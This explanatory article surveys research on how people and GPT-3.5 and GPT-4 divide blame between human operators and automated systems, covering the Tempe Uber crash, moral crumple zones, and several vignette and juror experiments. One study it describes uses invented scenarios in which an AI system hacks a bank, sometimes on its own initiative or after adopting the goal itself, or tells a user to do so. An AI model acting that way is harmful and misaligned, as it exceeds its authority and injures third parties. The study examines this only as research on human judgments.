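# How language models divide blame between people and AI systems when both are involved in a failure

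## What it means to divide blame between an operator and a machine

A joint failure is a harm that a person and an automated system both contributed to, through action or inaction. Examples include a crash in a partly automated car and a diagnosis that a doctor missed while using a decision-support program. Investigators, courts, newspapers and ordinary people have argued for decades over who deserves criticism for such harms. Anyone can now ask a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the same question. Whether its answers blame the human operator too much depends partly on what "blame" means and partly on how a researcher measures it.

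The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, shows how many parties one such harm can involve. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system was traveling at 45 mph at night when Herzberg began pushing her bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but, the NTSB found, never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake in emergencies and relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to step in. Vasquez was looking down toward her phone until about one second before the collision, and began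 to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

At least six candidates could be blamed here, including the driving system and its operator, Vasquez. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG) both developed the system and put it on the road, two roles that different companies often fill. Volvo manufactured the vehicle. Herzberg crossed where she should not have, with drugs in her blood that can impair judgment. Arizona's transportation department, in the NTSB's view, supervised the testing too loosely.

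### Blame, causal responsibility and liability

Causal responsibility is the extent to which an agent's act or omission caused the harm. Blame is the judgment that the agent deserves criticism for it. Liability is the legal duty to pay or answer for it, and only a legal person, such as a human being or a company, can have that duty. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024), a study by computer scientists and a lawyer at the University of York, applied similar distinctions to the Tempe crash. The table gives the study's assessment of the main parties.

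| Party | Causal contribution | Blame | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Yes: did not watch the road | Yes | Guilty plea to endangerment |
| Driving system | Yes: late warning | None: not a moral agent | None: not a legal person |
| Uber ATG | Yes: poor risk analysis, inactive automatic braking, little monitoring of drivers | Yes, for its safety culture | No criminal liability; no court ruling on civil liability |
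| Pedestrian | Yes: crossed illegally | Arguable | None |
| Regulators | Yes: weak oversight | No finding | None |

Every party in the table helped cause the death, but only the driver, Vasquez, was convicted of a crime. Sheila Polk, the prosecutor who reviewed the case, wrote to the county attorney in Phoenix that there was "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, but she did not clear the driver (Polk, 2019). Fortune (2019) reported that she wanted the police to investigate Vasquez further. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Uber settled with Herzberg's family without admitting liability, so no court ruled on what the company owed.

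The blame column is the easiest to dispute. Ryan and colleagues hold Uber ATG morally responsible for its safety culture but only causally responsible for its poor risk analysis, because its staff may have been under so much pressure that they weren't acting voluntarily. That excuse is easier to accept for an individual engineer than for the company.

Causal judgments also leave room for choosing which cause to name. The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the "probable cause" and listed Uber's shortcomings as contributing factors. Counterfactual judgments, which are about what would have happened had an agent acted otherwise, don't settle which failure was *the* cause, because Herzberg might have lived if either the driver had been watching the road or the automatic braking had been working. Choosing between them requires a further idea of whose job it was to prevent the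 crash.

Philosophers and lawyers distinguish these notions more carefully than survey participants do. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked people to rate how blameworthy each party to a crash was and how much each had caused the death. The two ratings did not differ significantly, so the researchers pooled them. Participants also gave substantial blame to cars, which on the York account cannot deserve any. Awad and colleagues suggest that participants may have had the company behind the car in mind, or may have meant "blame" in the thin sense in which a forest fire is to blame for driving people from their homes. A language model's rating of a car is ambiguous in the same way.

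### The moral crumple zone

The best-known account of how operators come to bear too much blame is *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. It describes how responsibility for a complex system's failure falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control over what the system did. Elish named the pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame and this protects the technology's reputation.

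One of her two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level. The operators inferred from a misleading reading that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the filter that set off the accident. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

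Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they put the plane into a stall and never recovered. French investigators listed the crew's responses alongside training and the feedback the aircraft gave its pilots. American news reports led with the pilots. CNN's story mentioned further down that Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

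US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. Certification standards count an autopilot as working correctly as long as it leaves the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot has officially failed. Someone who reads the rules and the official record carefully could therefore conclude "pilot error" without any prejudice against pilots, which is why Elish's claim concerns institutions and public accounts as much as individuals' judgments. Language models might come to favor the same verdict by learning from text that includes headlines and accident reports, but this is a conjecture, and Elish did not study language models.

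Elish expects operators to absorb blame mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicized accident, and where the system performed as its designers intended. She does not say that every automated system has a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and press reports blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and by the time the story became public, almost two years after the first overdose, months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer.

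Her paper relies on a few case histories chosen to illustrate an idea. It does not count accidents in which the manufacturer took the blame or measure what individual readers concluded. Tempe, which she also discusses, is an awkward example. Within days of the crash, and well before the NTSB's preliminary report described the software failures, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could face charges. Elish adds that Volvo's own braking system, which was inactive while Uber's software drove, would probably have stopped the car in time. All of that fits the pattern, but Vasquez was looking at her phone when her job was to watch the road. Elish answers that people are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely needs them, so the design of the job was itself questionable. Both points can be true, so heavy blame on an operator does not by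 itself establish a moral crumple zone. The blame must also exceed what the operator's control over the events would justify, and judging that requires an independent view of how much control the operator had.

*Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) compared how people judge occupants of driverless cars and passengers in ordinary taxis, none of whom could steer or brake. Across seven experiments with 2,668 participants in total, people held the driverless cars' occupants more responsible for an identical injury to a pedestrian. Participants expected these occupants to have foreseen what using such a car might lead to, but did not believe they had more control than the taxi passengers. They made these individual judgments without a headline or regulation to influence them.

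A related legal term is "liability sink", which Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) use in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* for a doctor who absorbs liability for an AI system's mistakes, as a heat sink draws unwanted heat out of a machine. Suppose a program recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes, and the doctor does not know that the program is less accurate for some ethnic groups. Guidance from the National Health Service in England leaves the final decision, and potentially the legal accountability, with the doctor. If the patient is injured and sues the software company, they have to find and prove a defect in an opaque product. A negligence claim against the doctor is cheaper and simpler, and the hospital, as employer, can pay. Lawton and colleagues are forecasting from the state of UK law and cite no run of court rulings against doctors.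 They see drivers in a similar position, since in many Tesla collisions the Autopilot system gave up control less than one second before the first impact.

### Two ways of comparing a person with a machine

Most experiments on these questions use vignettes, which are short written cases. The researcher varies the details of a case to see which ones change the judgment. These experiments have two basic designs, and their results are easy to confuse.

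In a single-actor comparison, one group of participants judges a harm caused by a person, another group judges the same harm caused by a machine, and the researcher compares their average ratings. Judging the machine more harshly for the same act and outcome is called a bias against machines, whether or not the difference is justified. The main study of language models on this subject, by Chu and colleagues, used this design with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

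In a shared-case allocation, each participant reads about one event involving both a person and a machine, and rates each party's responsibility or divides it between them. In one of Awad and colleagues' vignettes, a man is driving toward a pedestrian when his brakes fail, and the lane beside him is empty. Neither he nor the car's software, which can override him, changes lanes. Participants rated the driver and the car on separate 100-point scales, and blamed the car less. Separate scales let a participant give both parties 90, while splitting 100 points between them forces a trade-off, so the same opinion can produce different results in the two formats.

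The two designs can give opposite results even when the judge is consistent. The numbers in the following invented example are average blame ratings out of 100.

| Situation | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Drives alone and errs | 60 | 75 |
| Shares control, and both err | 66 | 44 |

This judge rates a machine that drives alone 15 points more harshly than a person who drives alone. In the shared case, the same judge gives the person 66 of the 110 points awarded, or 60 percent. The machine's rating drops by 31 points only because a person who could have prevented the crash was present. Anyone who saw only the top row would report a bias against machines and might wrongly predict that the operator would receive little of the blame.

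The bottom row also wouldn't prove that the judge had blamed the operator unfairly. A better test would keep the crash the same and vary how much control the operator had, for instance by cutting the warning time from ten seconds to half a second. If the operator's rating stayed at 66, the judge would be ignoring control, and the case for a moral crumple zone would be much stronger.

### How a language model comes to give a rating

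To obtain such a judgment from a language model, a researcher gives it a prompt containing the vignette, a question such as how much blame the driver deserves, and a scale from 0 to 100, usually with an instruction to reply with a number. The model computes probabilities for what might come next and, in the usual settings, draws its reply from them at random, so the same prompt can yield 70 one time and 80 the next. The researcher therefore repeats the prompt many times, each time in a new session so that earlier answers don't affect later ones. The researcher then treats each session as one participant and analyzes the ratings with the same statistics used for human volunteers.

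Comparing a model's effect size with a human one needs care, because a hundred sessions with one model are more like one person answering a hundred times than a hundred different people, and the answers may cluster tightly. Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, is the difference between two group means divided by the pooled standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread within the groups. Suppose people and a model both rate the machine 15 points more harshly than the person. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 25, Cohen's d is 0.6. If the model's ratings have a standard deviation of 5, it is 3.0, and the model looks five times as biased although the gap is the same.

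## How people divide blame in shared failures

Researchers need to know how heavily people blame operators before they can tell whether a language model blames them unusually heavily. Most of the human evidence comes from online experiments that use shared-case allocation, in which participants judge a person and a machine involved in the same harm. Participants' answers depend on the facts of the case, but also on whether the story mentions the developer and whether the questionnaire lets them blame the machine.

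### One driver's mistake, or both

Awad and colleagues provide the fullest set of numbers on how people divide blame for car crashes. In their main experiment, 786 Americans read about a car with two drivers. The primary driver steers, and the secondary driver watches and should step in when the primary driver makes a mistake. Either driver can be a person or a machine, which gives four combinations. A human primary driver with a machine as backup resembles Toyota's Guardian Angel, which can override the driver in an emergency. The reverse arrangement resembles Tesla's Autopilot. The all-human and all-machine cars are hypothetical and serve as comparisons.

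Each participant read about two crashes in one of these cars. In a "bad intervention", the primary driver correctly stays in lane, but the secondary driver swerves into the next lane and kills a pedestrian there. In a "missed intervention", the pedestrian is straight ahead, the primary driver doesn't swerve, and the secondary driver doesn't step in, so both have erred. The table gives each driver's average rating on a 100-point scale that combines blame and causal responsibility. The 95 percent confidence intervals extend two to four points on either side of each average.

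| Car (primary / secondary) | Bad intervention: primary | Bad intervention: secondary | Missed intervention: primary | Missed intervention: secondary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human / human | 21 | 84 | 74 | 74 |
| Human / machine | 19 | 84 | 78 | 53 |
| Machine / human | 16 | 87 | 57 | 73 |
| Machine / machine | 22 | 81 | 68 | 69 |

When only one driver made a mistake, participants gave 81 to 87 points to the one who swerved and 16 to 22 to the one who stayed on course. It made no significant difference whether the driver who swerved was a person or a machine.

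When both drivers erred, the human's blame rating stayed between 73 and 78, whether the other driver was a person or a machine. A machine was rated 68 or 69 when the other driver was also a machine. When the other driver was a person, the machine was rated only 57 as the primary driver and 53 as the backup, although it had behaved in exactly the same way. In cars shared by a person and a machine, the person was therefore rated roughly 15 to 25 points higher than the machine.

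A second experiment, with 779 participants, added cars with only one driver. A machine and a person each got 76 points for failing to swerve when driving alone. With an erring human partner, the machine's rating dropped 16 points to 60 as primary driver and 27 points to 49 as backup. With an erring machine partner, the person's rating dropped only 3 points to 73 and 6 points to 70 in the same roles.

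Participants rated the two drivers about equally competent, whether they did so before or after reading about the crash, so perceived incompetence doesn't explain why they blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues leave the reason open, but suggest that people may be unsure what it means to blame a machine. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same participants gave the backup machine 53 points of blame in one crash and 84 in the other, where only the machine had made a mistake.

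The effect also has limits. In a third experiment, 973 people judged cars that had to hit either one pedestrian or five. When both drivers let the car hit five, participants gave all parties between 37 and 42 points, with no significant difference between people and machines. People may not agree on what counts as a mistake in such a dilemma, so they seem to blame machines less only when each party has plainly failed.

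Awad and colleagues conclude that juries would probably let manufacturers off too easily when both drivers err, and that federal safety rules may be needed to correct for this. This conclusion goes some way beyond the data, because jurors hear lawyers argue about what the manufacturer knew and have to persuade each other, whereas these participants read a few sentences and moved a slider. The experiment is better suited as a baseline for a language model, because a model can read exactly the same sentences.

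### A study in which machines got no discount

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found, by contrast, that people blamed agents that broke a norm more than agents that kept to it, and that the size of this effect did not differ between humans and machines. Its three studies, with 628 participants in total, described a human and a machine that both acted autonomously and contributed independently to a harm in automated driving, medicine or military decision-making. In the third study, blame for one agent reduced blame for the other, whichever of them was the machine.

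Much of this agrees with Awad and colleagues, who also found that people and machines receive similar blame when only one of them errs. The findings differ on how one party's blame affects the other's. Meier and colleagues found that blame on either party reduced blame on the other equally. In the driving experiments, the reduction went almost entirely to the machine.

The most likely explanation is supervision. Awad and colleagues gave one driver the job of catching the other's mistakes, while Meier and colleagues studied agents that acted independently. Meier and colleagues interpret their results to mean that people hold a machine to human standards once they see it as autonomous. But supervision works as an explanation only if participants regarded the person as in charge regardless of the roles in the vignette. If people just blamed the supervisor more, they should have blamed the machine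 heavily in the human/machine car, where it was the supervisor. It got 53 points there, the lowest rating of any driver who had erred.

The range of settings could also matter, since Meier and colleagues' cases included medicine and war as well as driving. A direct test of supervision would change only one sentence of the missed-intervention crash, so that each driver controls part of the car and neither is responsible for watching the other. If the machine no longer received less blame than the human, supervision would be the cause of the difference.

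### Who chose the harmful act

A person may contribute to a harm just by giving an AI system a task. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on this with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Every vignette involves a man called Henry Brown, a widely used AI system, and the theft of millions of dollars from accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank. Participants rated each party separately from 0 to 100. The table shows the average blame ratings from the second and third experiments.

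| What happened | Human's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the AI to hack the bank, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| Brown asks the AI for money, and it chooses to hack the bank | 50 | 74 |
| The AI adopts the goal of getting money itself and hacks the bank | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells Brown to hack the bank, and he does | 87 | 57 |
| The AI tells Brown to make money, and he chooses to hack the bank | 94 | 26 |

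When only one party chose the crime, people blamed that party more, whether it was Brown or the AI. When one ordered the crime and the other carried it out, people blamed Brown more in either role. Similarly, in the missed-intervention crash, people blamed the human more whether he was the primary driver or the backup.

Reversing the roles also lets us compare a person and an AI in the same position. For deciding on its own to rob a bank, the AI got 74 points and Brown got 94. For a harmless request that the other party turned into a crime, Brown got 50 and the AI 26. The human got at least 20 points more in both positions. Neither Awad and colleagues nor Meier and colleagues found such a gap where only one party was at fault. But hacking a bank is a deliberate crime and a bad swerve is a mistake, and people may find it harder to attribute criminal intent to a machine than clumsiness.

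When Brown ordered the hack, participants blamed him nearly twice as much as the AI, and counterfactual judgments don't account for the gap. Participants put the chance that the hack would have happened without Brown at 24 on the 100-point scale, and without the AI at 22, so they considered the two contributions about equally necessary.

Carro and Lagnado attribute much of the pattern to autonomy: people hold an agent responsible to the extent that it directs itself. The evidence for this is mixed. The AI gains autonomy between the first and second rows of the table, but Brown also changes from "a malicious user" to an ordinary one with an innocent request. Either change could have lowered his rating from 87 to 50. The third row is a cleaner test because the AI now picks its own goal as well as its methods, and Brown has only talked about his plans, yet neither rating moved by more than a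 point from the second row.

Their fourth experiment added the company that developed the AI. In the version where Brown asks only for money, the developer has skipped safety tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants gave the developer 82 points, the AI 68 and Brown 36. Brown's rating was down from 50 in the story without a developer, while the AI's did not change significantly. Brown's rating fell even though the new vignette made him look worse. In it, he left the AI running unsupervised while he went grocery shopping, although the developer expected users to keep watch.

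The comparison is between two separately recruited groups, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044). It also disappeared in the version where Brown is a criminal who orders the hack. In that version, the developer had found the dangerous capability in testing and released the product anyway. The developer got 78 points and Brown got 88, about what he had received alone.

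A negligent developer might lower the user's blame because people think the developer deserves it more, but the user's rating may also fall simply because there are more candidates to blame. The fifth experiment had no developer. It described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, and Brown's rating fell even further, from 50 to 28. His conduct was the same, and participants didn't have a fixed number of points to divide. A vignette with two candidates will therefore tend to produce a higher blame rating for the user than one with three or four, which matters when comparing a model's ratings with human ones from a different study.

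### When nobody knows who made the mistake

These vignettes all specify exactly who did what, but the record of a real failure is often vaguer. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) studied what people assume when the record doesn't show who was at fault. Their four experiments, with 1,801 participants in total, were set in an imaginary bank where a loan officer worked with either an AI system or a human colleague. An internal investigation found that the team had made an error, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, but did not identify which member was to blame.

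Participants divided responsibility with a slider that ran from one team member to the other, so giving the officer more meant giving the partner less. In some experiments they imagined being the officer, and in others they read about an employee in that role. In every experiment, they gave the officer more responsibility when the partner was an AI than when the partner was a human colleague. The difference was 7 points in the first experiment and roughly 9 to 13 in the others, with Cohen's d between 0.24 and 0.71. It was about as large for a filing error that caused another team some overtime as for falsified financial records.

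People assign more responsibility to a human working with an AI than to one working with a human colleague, but not necessarily more than they assign to the AI. In the first experiment, participants who imagined working with an AI gave themselves 48 points out of 100, while those who imagined working with a human colleague gave themselves 41. The officer working with an AI received close to two thirds of the responsibility, with averages of 64 or 65, only when participants judged another employee rather than themselves. People gave themselves about 9 points less than they gave others. This actor-observer asymmetry was the same size whether the partner was a human or an AI.

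Participants also disagreed more than the averages suggest. In the second experiment, ratings for the officer with a human colleague clustered around the middle of the slider, with a standard deviation of 11 in the serious case, compared with 23 when the partner was an AI. Some participants evidently assigned nearly all the blame to the person while others blamed the AI, so the average of about 65 does not reflect a typical participant's view.

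Nyilasy and colleagues explain the effect by perceived autonomy. In their second experiment, participants rated the officer as much more autonomous than the AI, at 70 to 72 on a slider between the two, compared with about 53 when the partner was human. This difference statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which the AI partner raised the officer's responsibility. Neither beliefs about whether the partner had a mind nor feeling threatened by AI at work accounted for the increase. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have been justifying their earlier answer. The researchers did not preregister the studies.

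They argue that an even split was the only justified answer, since nothing in the story indicated which member was at fault. That is debatable, because people know that banks generally expect an employee to check a program's output and overrule it when it is wrong. Participants who assumed this had a reason to blame the employee more. The experiments show that people blame the human by default when the facts are missing, but they don't show that this default is unfair.

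The slider also can't show whether participants blamed the person more or the machine less. Awad and colleagues used separate scales for the two, and almost all of the difference was in how much participants blamed the machine.

### How much control the operator had

*In the loop, out of sync* (2026), an anonymized conference abstract, describes two experiments that examine control more directly. They involve an AI triage system that wrongly classifies an arriving patient as low priority, and the patient dies a preventable death. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the hospital IT staff who designed it, and the hospital board that commissioned it.

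The first experiment, with 260 participants, compared three arrangements. With the nurse "in the loop", the system can't act until the nurse authorizes its decision. With the nurse "on the loop", the system acts by itself and the nurse intervenes only when necessary. With the nurse "out of the loop", the hospital in effect hands over control once the system is running.

Ratings of the nurse depended heavily on whether she had any part in the decision. People made almost no distinction between a nurse who had to approve each decision (in the loop) and one who only had to notice when something went wrong (on the loop). But her ratings in both roles differed from her rating out of the loop by more than 1.39 in Cohen's d, a very large effect. Ratings of the IT staff and the board also differed significantly when the nurse was out of the loop, by more than 0.73. The system's rating hardly changed.

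Regulators and scholars put much weight on that distinction, which has a practical basis. A nurse who approves every case sees every case, while one who steps in only when needed has to spot a rare error among many correct results, which people do badly. If participants had that difficulty in mind, they should have blamed the on-the-loop nurse less. They could also have held, without contradiction, that both nurses had a duty to catch the error and failed. It is unclear from the abstract which view participants took.

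The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied the quality of the system. In the good version, the system responds to the considerations that the people involved would regard as morally decisive, and at least one person understands what it can and can't do. In the bad version, these conditions aren't met. This difference significantly affected the ratings of the IT staff and the board, which the paper describes as blame moving up the chain, but had no detectable effect on the nurse's ratings.

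The designers' share of the blame rose, but the nurse's did not fall. This is the most suggestive evidence of a crumple zone in the human literature, because a nurse working with a system that nobody properly understands has less real control than one working with a good system. But the effects on the IT staff and the board were small, at 2 to 3 percent of the variance left after accounting for the other factors, so little blame shifted that could have eased the nurse's share. The result also comes from a single scenario, in work that had not yet been published in full.

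### When the machine can't be blamed

A court can assign fault only to legal persons, so any blame people feel toward an AI system has to go to someone else or disappear. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where it goes. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases. In one, an AI system deletes a business's data from a shared server whose manager had ignored two emails advising him to make backups.

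Before the jurors assigned fault, the researchers taught them simplified legal tests of carelessness, causation and foreseeability. In the first phase, the jurors divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that runs it (the deployer). In the second, they learned that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and they divided the fault again among the other three.

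Of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, only 69 (36 percent) assigned the AI any fault in at least one of them. That is far fewer than the driving experiments would suggest, where machines that had clearly made a mistake received average blame scores between 49 and 84 points. Legal training and having to divide a fixed 100 percent of the fault probably both discourage people from blaming a machine.

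Whether fault "leaked" from the AI to the victim or the user depends on where it should have gone. One standard assigns all of the AI's share to the deployer, as an employer answers for an employee. The other, proportional rescaling, removes the AI and increases everyone else's share by the same factor. If a is the AI's original percentage share and s is another party's, the rescaled share is 100 × s / (100 − a). American courts usually do something like this with the share of a defendant who can't pay.

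Three jurors gave identical answers in the first phase of a case about a leaked manuscript. They assigned 10 percent of the blame to the victim, 40 percent to the deployer, 35 percent to the user and 15 percent to the AI. Rescaling multiplies the first three shares by 100/85. The table compares the two standards with what these jurors did next.

| | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: deployer absorbs the AI's 15 percent | 10 | 55 | 35 |
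| Standard: proportional rescaling | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 |
| Juror A | 10 | 55 | 35 |
| Juror B | 12 | 47 | 41 |
| Juror C | 25 | 30 | 45 |

Juror A passed all of the AI's fault to the deployer. Juror B kept the three parties in the same proportions, which counts as leakage by the first standard but not by the second. When the AI was removed, Juror C reduced the deployer's fault and more than doubled the victim's, which counts as leakage by both standards.

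Jurors had given the AI some fault in 97 individual verdicts. By the first standard, some of that fault leaked in 71 of them, or 73 percent. It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23, and to both in 17. The proportional standard can't apply to two verdicts that had put all the fault on the AI. By that standard, fault leaked in 26 of the remaining 95, or 27 percent. It went to the user alone in 13, to the victim alone in 10, and to both in 3.

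The larger figure counts jurors as having shifted blame onto the user even if they only kept the existing proportions. The 27 percent is better evidence, but it counts only verdicts that moved in one direction. Other jurors could have given the deployer more than its rescaled share, so the figure isn't a net shift in the deployer's favor. The study also had no comparison group that answered twice without any other change, and some people change their numbers whenever a researcher asks again.

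The users who are given more of the blame in this study include a scammer who fakes a kidnapping with a cloned voice. The users in the data-loss and manuscript cases are closer to an operator caught up in someone else's failure.

In a third phase, Nguyen and colleagues taught the jurors a rule for converting fault into damages, and a live calculator showed the resulting payments. Some of these rules have a cutoff, such as one that gives the victim nothing if the victim bears half of the fault or more. Few jurors changed their findings to avoid a cutoff. They crossed the relevant threshold in 10 of 258 verdicts under rules with a cutoff, compared with 3 of 131 under rules without one. Once jurors had decided who was at fault, their judgments were fairly stable, even when they could see who would pay.

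### What a moral crumple zone would look like in the numbers

An operator can get more blame than the machine without getting more than their control would justify, as in the driving experiments. When both drivers erred, a person paired with a machine got 78 points of blame as primary driver and 73 as backup. A person who did the same thing when paired with another person got 74 in either role. Being paired with a machine therefore added at most 4 points to a person's blame, while the machine got 10 to 15 points less than a person in the same role.

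The result could be much the same for a jury dividing damages, since the human primary driver's share of all the points awarded rises from half to 59 percent. But the remedy would differ. If the human's rating is about right and the machine's is too low, people need reminding of what the manufacturer did wrong, rather than persuading to go easier on the driver, who in this vignette had a clear chance to swerve.

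Varying the operator's warning time would show whether blame depends on how much control the operator has. A convincing demonstration would also need a version in which the operator supervises another person under the same constraints, because people may be hard on supervisors whether they oversee a machine or a person. It would also have to include the designers among those who could be blamed, since the blame assigned to Brown fell by 14 points when the developer was added to the story.

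Suppose an operator with half a second's warning gets 70 points, nearly as many as one with ten seconds. A person supervising a human driver, with the same half second, gets 40, and the manufacturer gets 45. The operator would then be absorbing blame because the partner is a machine, since a difference in control could not explain the result. None of these experiments includes all the comparisons needed to test for this. The triage study varies the operator's control and includes the designers, but has no human partner in place of the machine. The lending study has the human partner but does not address control.

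People can assign some blame even to an operator who had no power to prevent a failure. In Awad and colleagues' study, participants gave 30 to 33 points to the person inside a fully autonomous car, who could do nothing to prevent the crash. A language model that gives a helpless operator 30 points is therefore close to the human ratings, whether or not those ratings are justified.

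## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on crashes caused by a person or by a machine

The most direct evidence on how language models judge human and machine drivers comes from *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In 2023, the researchers used ChatGPT's website to give crash reports to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models then behind ChatGPT. They compared the models' ratings with those of human volunteers. The article appeared online in July 2025, about two years after the models gave their answers.

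In all three studies in the article, the model rated either a human driver or a machine driver in each chat session, never both.

### Study 1: a car with shared control

Study 1 repeated an experiment by Liu and Du (2022) with 325 Chinese participants. They read about a semi-automated car, in which a person and an automated driving system share control, and then read a made-up news report of a crash that killed a pedestrian. About half read that the driver caused the crash, and the rest read that the automated system did. On scales from 1 to 10, participants rated how bad the crash made them feel, how much the driver or the system deserved blame, and how far that driver or system had caused the death.

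Liu and Du found a "blame attribution asymmetry", in which people blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than they blamed a driver who caused the same crash. According to *People Blame a Vehicle’s Automated System More Than Its Driver*, a Society for Risk Analysis press release about the research, participants also judged crashes caused by the automation to be more severe and less acceptable, whether someone was injured or killed, and thought the victims should receive more compensation.

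Chu and colleagues gave the models the same materials in Chinese and aimed for 90 sessions per crash with each model. When a model refused to give a number, they asked again, up to three times. The question about feelings caused most of the problems. GPT-3.5 gave no usable number in 12.8 percent of sessions and GPT-4 in 3.9 percent. GPT-3.5 often chose a neutral 5 and added that a language model has no emotions.

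The table shows average ratings from people and GPT-4. The "machine" column covers the automated system and its manufacturer together, because the question named both.

| Judge and question | Machine | Driver | Gap | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, blame | 7.92 | 7.42 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4, blame | 9.01 | 8.30 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| People, causal responsibility | 7.90 | 7.22 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
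| GPT-4, causal responsibility | 9.73 | 9.32 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

GPT-4 rated the machine higher on both questions, as people did. GPT-3.5's ratings did not differ significantly between the machine and the human driver, though its blame ratings were slightly higher for the human driver (d = −0.24).

GPT-4 blamed both the machine and the driver more than people did. It gave a driver who caused the crash a blame score of 8.30, compared with 7.42 from the Chinese participants. A model can therefore be biased against machines and still judge human drivers severely, which the gap between its machine and driver scores would not show on its own.

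### Study 2: crashes caused by bad luck

For Study 2, Chu and colleagues took four crashes in which the driver was unlucky from experiments that Hidalgo and colleagues published in 2021 with American participants. In two, a pedestrian or a dog runs in front of the vehicle. In the other two, the driver swerves to avoid a falling tree, loses control and injures a pedestrian or a dog on the sidewalk. Some participants read that a person was driving, and others read that the car was driverless.

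Chu and colleagues ran 132 sessions in English for each combination of model, crash and type of driver. The models rated the harm, intention and moral rightness of the driver's action, and the driver's responsibility for it, on scales from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The researchers had no access to Hidalgo's raw data, so they could compare the models with people only on the direction of the results. The table gives the driverless car's rating minus the human driver's, pooled across the four crashes.

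| Question | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How harmful was the action? | Car higher | +0.07 | +0.08 |
| How morally right was it? | Car lower | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.08 |
| How intentional was it? | Car higher | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.08 |
| How responsible is the driver? | Car higher | −0.07 | Car lower in the two falling-tree crashes |

Both models rated the car's action as more harmful than the human driver's, and GPT-4 also rated it as less right. But the models tended to hold the car less responsible than the driver, whereas people held it more responsible. The models' ratings of intention also differed in the opposite direction from people's, although both models rated intention as low for the car and the driver. The differences are small, less than one step on the scale.

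Chu and colleagues describe Study 2 as replicating the bias against machines, except in the responsibility ratings. But of the four ratings, responsibility is the most relevant to who gets blamed, and the models rated a human driver slightly more responsible than a driverless car.

### Study 3: a new crash

Chu and colleagues wrote a new crash scenario because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have encountered the published ones, and the human answers to them, in their training data. In one version, a vehicle suddenly changes lanes, and a driver working for a supermarket chain swerves to avoid it, loses control and kills a pedestrian on the sidewalk. In the other, a fully automated vehicle does the same. In November 2023, 259 Chinese participants rated one version each, and the researchers ran 117 English-language sessions per version with each model. They reused the three questions from Study 1, which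 combined the machine with its manufacturer.

| Judge and question | Machine | Driver | Gap | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, blame | 6.73 | 5.24 | 1.49 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4, blame | 6.72 | 3.80 | 2.92 | 3.05 |
| GPT-3.5, blame | 6.38 | 5.35 | 1.03 | 1.31 |
| People, causal responsibility | 6.82 | 6.08 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4, causal responsibility | 7.89 | 6.45 | 1.44 | 1.13 |
| GPT-3.5, causal responsibility | 6.78 | 6.06 | 0.72 | 0.59 |

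This time both models rated the machine higher on both questions. GPT-3.5 again often failed to give a usable blame rating. The reported degrees of freedom imply that it gave one in only 179 of 234 sessions.

GPT-4 and the human participants gave the machine almost exactly the same blame. The gap between machine and driver is larger for GPT-4 entirely because it was more lenient toward the unlucky human driver, giving 3.80 points of blame where people gave 5.24. Calling this "road rage" against the machine is therefore misleading.

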